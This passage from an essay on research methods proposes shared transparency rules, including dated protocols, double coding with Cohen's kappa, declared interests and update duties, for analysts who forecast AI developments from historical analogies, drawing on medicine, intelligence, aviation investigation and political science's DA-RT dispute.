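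Each analyst has good reasons for her choice, so more care won't settle their disagreement. A rule about what counts as an AI winter would, but they have to accept it before they know which of them it favours. Both now know what answer any rule would give, so if the first proposes counting only slumps that reduced the membership of AI societies, the second will suspect her of choosing the rule for its result, and may be right. Unlike the Ulysses principle, which binds one researcher to criteria she chose herself, a shared rule binds two rivals, and each has a reason to look for slanted wording in what the other proposes.

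Analysts in a small field will rarely be that ignorant of the answer. Anyone who wants to forecast AI winters has already read about the 1970s. Rivals can deal with this by agreeing on rules for a class of questions, such as all forecasts based on a count of past slumps in a technology. Each rival will then expect to win some cases and lose others.

### Seven components

A source protocol is a written statement, made before reading, of how an analyst will find, choose and weigh accounts. To satisfy a rival, it needs a date the analyst can't alter, so she should file it with a journal, a funder or a public registry. In it she should list the catalogues and languages she will search, her definitions, and the result that would count against her claim. Readers can then tell if she changed her criteria after seeing the evidence. Writing the protocol might take a day or two. She can amend it later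 if she dates the amendment. Readers won't be able to tell from the protocol if an analyst already knew the literature and wrote the protocol to fit it.

The analyst should also list the accounts she found and left out, with a reason for each. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) did this for cases. It rated six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the voluntary promises of leading AI companies, and named four others it had considered and excluded. China was one of them, because Rost could not read the regulations in Chinese. A reader who thinks China would have changed the result knows what to check. Rost also expected critics to say that the voluntary promises biased the result, and so examined the main pattern with and without them. A list like this helps readers spot "pick-and-mix". It takes little work if the analyst keeps it from the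 start, but it is tedious to reconstruct afterwards.

An analyst can state the main disputes in half a page by listing the positions that historians hold, identifying the one her forecast relies on, and giving the forecast under the others. If the analysts had done this, the institute would have received both 13% and 25% from each of them. The drawback is that analysts have to read books they would prefer to skip.

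Page references are the easiest component to provide, so analysts have the least excuse for omitting them. They let readers catch misquotations, but only if readers check the book.

The rules should require analysts to declare their employer, their funders and any shares they own in AI companies, as well as any forecast they have published that the result would support or undermine. *The Qualitative Transparency Deliberations* (2021), which came out of a three-year consultation among several hundred political scientists, records no disagreement about the value of declaring conflicts of interest, though participants discussed it less than other topics. A declared interest doesn't show that the work is wrong, but some readers will use it as an excuse to dismiss sound work. A bigger problem in AI is that nearly everyone has some connection to a company or a campaign, so a vague declaration such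 as "has links to industry" is almost useless, and a specific one such as "owns shares in Nvidia" is better.

Finally, the rules should require analysts to update their forecasts when someone revises or retracts an account they relied on. In 1992, analysts would have had to revisit any forecast based on the first Chernobyl report, and in 2021 any forecast based on the Seshat paper on moralizing gods. Without this duty, analysts can keep relying on a retracted history for years. But no analyst can monitor every source forever, so the duty should have an end date and cover only accounts whose revision would change the forecast.

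That leaves separate coding by two or more people, which takes the most explaining.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, each read accounts of the same 40 product failures and decide, without consulting each other, whether competitive pressure contributed. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Ana: no | 6 | 18 | 24 |
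| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Ana and Ben agree on 32 of the 40, or 80%, but two people answering at random would also agree fairly often. Ana said yes 40% of the time and Ben 50%. If they had answered at random in those proportions, both would have said yes in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases and no in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so they would have agreed on half.

In 1960 the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that corrects for this:

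kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so Ana and Ben achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often cite a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, which labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary.

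The eight disagreements are more useful than the label. In six of them Ben said yes and Ana said no, which suggests that Ben needs less evidence before he calls something pressure. Ben and Ana can tighten the definition and code a new batch. *The Qualitative Transparency Deliberations* suggests that coders record and publish their discussions of such disagreements, so readers can see how the definition changed.

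Kappa matters most for rare events. Suppose two coders search 40 technologies for sudden jumps, and each finds two, with no overlap. They agree on the other 36 technologies, or 90%. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. The 90% agreement looks excellent even though the coders agreed on none of the jumps. Rare events can also produce a low kappa when coders do reasonably well, which is a good reason to publish the whole table of their agreements and disagreements.

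A high kappa shows that two people applied a definition consistently, but both could still be wrong. The analyst who coded six product failures from journalists' accounts could give a colleague the same accounts and get complete agreement. (If both coded all six as "high", kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide by zero.) The coders should therefore hold different expectations and work from both kinds of account. An AI model can serve as a cheap extra coder, but two runs of the same model are hardly independent.

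Double coding roughly doubles the work, though two coders can both rate a random quarter of the cases and divide the rest. Many researchers skip it. Rost made all 36 ratings alone, noted that most published studies of this type have a single analyst, and called independent raters the most important next step. As a less laborious substitute, Rost published the evidence for each rating and marked the borderline ones, so that critics can dispute individual ratings instead of the whole study.

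### Four working models

Medical researchers have the most complete rules. In a systematic review, they try to find every study on a question, using a method they stated in advance. They can register this plan, called a protocol, in PROSPERO, a public database that the University of York opened in 2011. Cochrane, an international network that publishes such reviews, expects at least two people to decide separately which studies qualify. Under the PRISMA reporting checklist, the review should include a diagram showing how many records the team found and how many it excluded at each stage.

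The model only partly applies to histories, because they vary more than drug trials do. Trials of the same drug may all report how many patients died, but histories of the Cold War answer different questions. Reviews are also slow. Rohit Borah and colleagues calculated in 2017 that reviews registered in PROSPERO took an average of about 67 weeks from registration to publication.

Political scientists have tried to connect each claim to the passage that supports it. Andrew Moravcsik proposed in 2010 that authors link their citations to annotated excerpts from the original sources. *Annotation for transparent inquiry* (Karcher and Weber, 2019) describes how the Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University developed the idea further. A reader clicks on a sentence and sees one or more of the following: a source excerpt of 100 to 150 words, a translation, a full citation, a link to the document,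 and a note on how the evidence supports the claim.

The repository tested this at two workshops in 2018. Reviewers first marked the places in an article where they wanted more evidence, then reread it with the author's annotations. Many found answers to their initial questions and new things to criticise, which is what a rival analyst would want. But preparing the annotations took about as much time and energy as writing the article. The participants were volunteers or people the organisers had picked, so ordinary authors might be less patient. According to *Annotation for Transparent Inquiry (ATI)*, Cambridge University Press now offers the method to its authors. Karcher and Weber let authors choose which claims to annotate, so an analyst could annotate just the three or four that would change her forecast.

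American intelligence agencies, which have to work faster, follow *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. Analysts should cite the most original usable source, with a page number where there is one. The directive strongly encourages a "source summary statement", which covers the sources' strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most to the main judgments, and which conflict. When a crisis leaves no time for sourcing, an agency can issue a report without it but must reissue the report with full sourcing within 30 days. Analysts who cite something that might vanish, such as a web page or a phone call, must keep a record of it, normally for at least a year. According to Federal News Network, another standard, from December 2024, covers how to cite public and commercial data,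 including services that use AI.

Almost all of this would suit people who write about AI for governments, except the agencies' practice of removing the sourcing from anything they release to the public. Agencies have reasons to protect their informants, but an AI analyst who removed the sourcing would defeat the purpose of the rules.

The model for accident investigators is *Annex 13*, the investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. Under these rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators must work separately from any proceedings that assign blame. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator and have unrestricted access to the evidence. After high-profile accidents, it should publish the established facts within 30 days. A country must reopen an investigation it conducted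 if significant new evidence appears.

Compliance is much weaker than the text. The final report is due within twelve months "if possible", as ICAO puts it, and IFATCA's *Joint Position Paper*, which air traffic controllers, pilots, airlines and manufacturers issued together, points out that a country that misses the date owes the public an interim statement. Yet a paper for ICAO's Assembly reports that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a final report. (Some of the later investigations may simply have been unfinished.)

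| Model | Worth copying | Doesn't transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews in medicine | Registered protocols, counts of exclusions, two people selecting | The assumption that all sources answer one question |
| Annotated citations | Excerpts behind the claims that matter most | Annotating everything |
| Intelligence sourcing | The summary of sources and the 30-day rule for urgent work | Removing sources from public versions |
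| Air accident investigation | Early facts, separation from blame, the duty to reopen | Legal power to obtain evidence |

### The dispute over the transparency statement

Political scientists have shown how an attempt at common rules can go wrong. In *Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT)* (2015), the editors of 26 journals promised that by 15 January 2016 they would require authors to deposit their cited data in a trusted digital repository and explain how they had analysed it. Authors with restricted data, such as confidential interviews, had to notify the editor, who could grant an exemption or decline to review the article.

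Quantitative researchers mostly accepted this, since many already shared datasets and code, but many researchers who work with interviews, fieldwork and archives did not accept it. Inside Higher Ed reported that by November 2015 about 1,200 scholars, including ten former presidents of the American Political Science Association, had signed a petition for delay. Jeffrey Isaac, the editor of *Perspectives on Politics*, refused to sign the editors' statement, according to Duck of Minerva's *Put a DA-RT in It* (2015).

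The objectors argued that an interview transcript can identify someone in a dictatorship even after the researcher removes the name, and that people may say less if they know strangers will read their words. They also argued that preparing documents takes time, which is hardest on junior scholars and poorer universities, and that researchers might avoid dangerous subjects altogether. Interpretive researchers, who study what events mean to the people involved, objected to the idea itself. They often deny that "data" exist apart from the observer's interpretation, so they thought a rule about sharing data would make their work look substandard. Yanow, one of the critics, asked what problem the policy solved.

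Supporters replied that the statement already protected confidential sources. Christensen, who worked on research transparency, added that voluntary data sharing had demonstrably not worked well. The *Editors' Note* in *Political Analysis* said that the journal already had such policies, so there was nothing to delay.

The statement clearly allowed researchers to protect sensitive material, as its supporters said. Pepinsky (2015) agreed in *The DA-RT Petition*, but signed the petition anyway because he wanted a wider discussion. Still, an exemption at an editor's discretion is weak protection for a young researcher who needs to publish, since the same editor could refuse to consider the article.

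The journals kept the statement despite the petition, and 27 journals had signed the statement by March 2019. Inside Higher Ed reported that the association's president and president-elect backed more transparency but accepted that different journals and subfields might take different approaches. The association's section for qualitative research then voted on whether to hold a consultation. Just under half of its members took part, and 98% of those voting were in favour. Thirteen working groups collected comments online and finished their reports in 2018.

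They found no single transparency standard that could work for every kind of qualitative research. Everyone agreed that journals should not demand data sharing in all cases. The group on written sources favoured sharing extended excerpts where the burden was reasonable, while the groups on ethnography and on research in authoritarian countries opposed sharing any raw material. Still, most groups agreed that authors should explain how they obtained their evidence and reached their conclusions. Some participants had moved further away from common rules. Pepinsky (2016), the same signer, wrote in *Qualitative Transparency Deliberations* that he had come to oppose any discipline-wide policy on how to present evidence.

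Much of this dispute would arise over interviews with staff at AI companies, who could lose their jobs, rather than over published histories of technology, which an analyst can cite without putting anyone at risk. Any common rules should therefore let an analyst withhold a name if she explains how that person could have known what they reported. The dispute also shows the problem with drafting rules before consulting the people they affect. Those with the most to lose assumed that the rules were against them, and the exemptions did not reassure them.

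### Objections to common rules

Critics could say that common rules would favour one school of history. A rule that prefers recent professional historians helps whichever school is currently fashionable, and a rule that requires coding helps scholars who think the past divides neatly into categories. This objection is serious for rules about which accounts to believe, but weaker for rules about disclosure. Gill, Gill and Roulet, in *Constructing Trustworthy Historical Narratives*, write for historians who regard every history as one interpretation among several and don't think objectivity is possible. They still urge them to make their decisions visible so that others can question those decisions and consider alternatives. An analyst can therefore say which school she relied on without conceding that it is biased or that a neutral account exists.

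Part of the objection still holds, because a historian who thinks "AI winter" is a misleading category will not be satisfied by two coders who agree on how to apply it. The rules should require coding only when an analyst publishes a count or a percentage, and the statement of disputes should include anyone who rejects the categories. Analysts from several schools should also help draft the rules, for the reason political scientists discovered in 2015.

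Rules could also slow urgent work. A minister who needs to know whether to restrict a model can't wait 67 weeks. The intelligence directive handles this best, by letting analysts issue the report immediately and complete the sourcing within 30 days. But the minister may have decided by then, and analysts may be less willing to finish the sourcing. Urgent reports should therefore include page references and declared interests from the first day, since both take minutes. Only slower steps, such as double coding, should wait.

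The hardest objection to answer is that rules encourage box-ticking. An analyst could file a vague protocol, list excluded books that she never opened, and present the result as rigorous. *The Qualitative Transparency Deliberations* warns that a long appendix can obscure the most important features of the research. Møller, writing for Broadstreet, concedes that his own "straitjacket" might hinder researchers more than it helps them. There seems to be no direct test of whether rules like these make forecasts from history more accurate.

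Spot checks would help more than longer forms. If 8% of an analyst's citations seriously misrepresented their sources, as in medical journals, a checker who opened 20 at random would find at least one such error with a probability of

1 − 0.92^20 = 81%

An afternoon of checking would therefore expose most careless reports. The checker should also look up the citations that a rival analyst picks, because the rival knows which ones the argument depends on.

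### A draft rule set

The draft below applies the rules to a claim analysts might make after reading about tobacco: "Most AI companies that discover a serious danger in a product will hide it for at least a year, because most companies in earlier industries did." One analyst believes the claim, and a rival thinks it rests on a few notorious cases. Both sign the rules before either starts reading.

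| Rule | Applied to the claim |
|---|---|
| **1. File a dated protocol.** Define the terms, say how you will find cases, name the mechanism that AI would have to share, and say what would count against the claim. | A "serious danger" is a risk of death to ordinary users. The year starts with the first internal document that describes it. The analysts draw 30 products at random from safety recalls and 30 from lawsuits. The mechanism is that disclosure would cost sales. The historical claim fails if fewer than half of the companies in both groups hid the danger. |
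| **2. List the accounts you opened and rejected,** with a reason for each. | The list includes company histories that both analysts distrust, and names the languages that neither could read. |
| **3. State the main disputes** and give the result under each reading. | Historians may disagree about whether managers understood an early warning. The analysts report the share of companies that hid a danger with those cases counted both ways. |
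| **4. Give page numbers,** and excerpts for the claims that matter most. | Each product has a page reference for the date when the company knew. The ten closest cases have excerpts. |
| **5. Have two people code separately** if you publish a number. Report the full table and kappa. | The believer and the sceptic each code all 60 products. They may answer "unknown", and they report the highest and lowest shares that the unknown cases allow. |
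| **6. Declare interests.** | Each lists employers, funders, shares in AI companies, paid work on lawsuits, and anything already published about the claim. |
| **7. Update for five years.** When someone revises an important account, say within 30 days whether the result changes. | A court might release papers showing that a company knew two years earlier than historians thought. |
| **8. Mark urgent work as provisional.** Follow rules 4 and 6 at once and the others by a stated date. | A minister who needs an answer this week gets the best-documented cases, without a percentage. |
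| **9. Explain any rule you did not follow.** | If the sceptic drops out, the report says that only one person coded the products. |

Two groups of products are needed because each has a different bias. Recalls are likely to overrepresent companies that eventually told the public, and lawsuits are likely to overrepresent companies accused of hiding something. If the share is above half in both groups, the historical half of the claim is well supported. If it is 20% among recalls and 80% among lawsuits, the answer depends mostly on where the analysts look, and neither analyst should publish a single figure. Both groups omit dangers that never came to light, and no rule can correct for that.

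Two rivals could adopt these rules without anyone's permission, and a few such pairs would show which rules are worth the effort. Journals and think tanks could require them for reports that argue from history, and so could governments that commission advice on AI. Enforcement would be harder, because nobody has the authority over AI analysts that the Director of National Intelligence has over American intelligence agencies. It would have to rely on money and reputation. A funder could hold back the last payment until a checker had looked up 20 of the report's citations, and a public register could show whose updates were overdue. ICAO's South American office has tried something similar. It publishes the region's final accident reports on one page and calls or visits the authorities that have not yet submitted theirs. The office says investigations are far less likely to be forgotten as a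 result.

A funder that supports analysts on both sides of a dispute is probably best placed to introduce the rules, since it can ask both to sign them before it pays either. But many funders in this field have strong views about AI risk, so the two analysts should choose the checker together.
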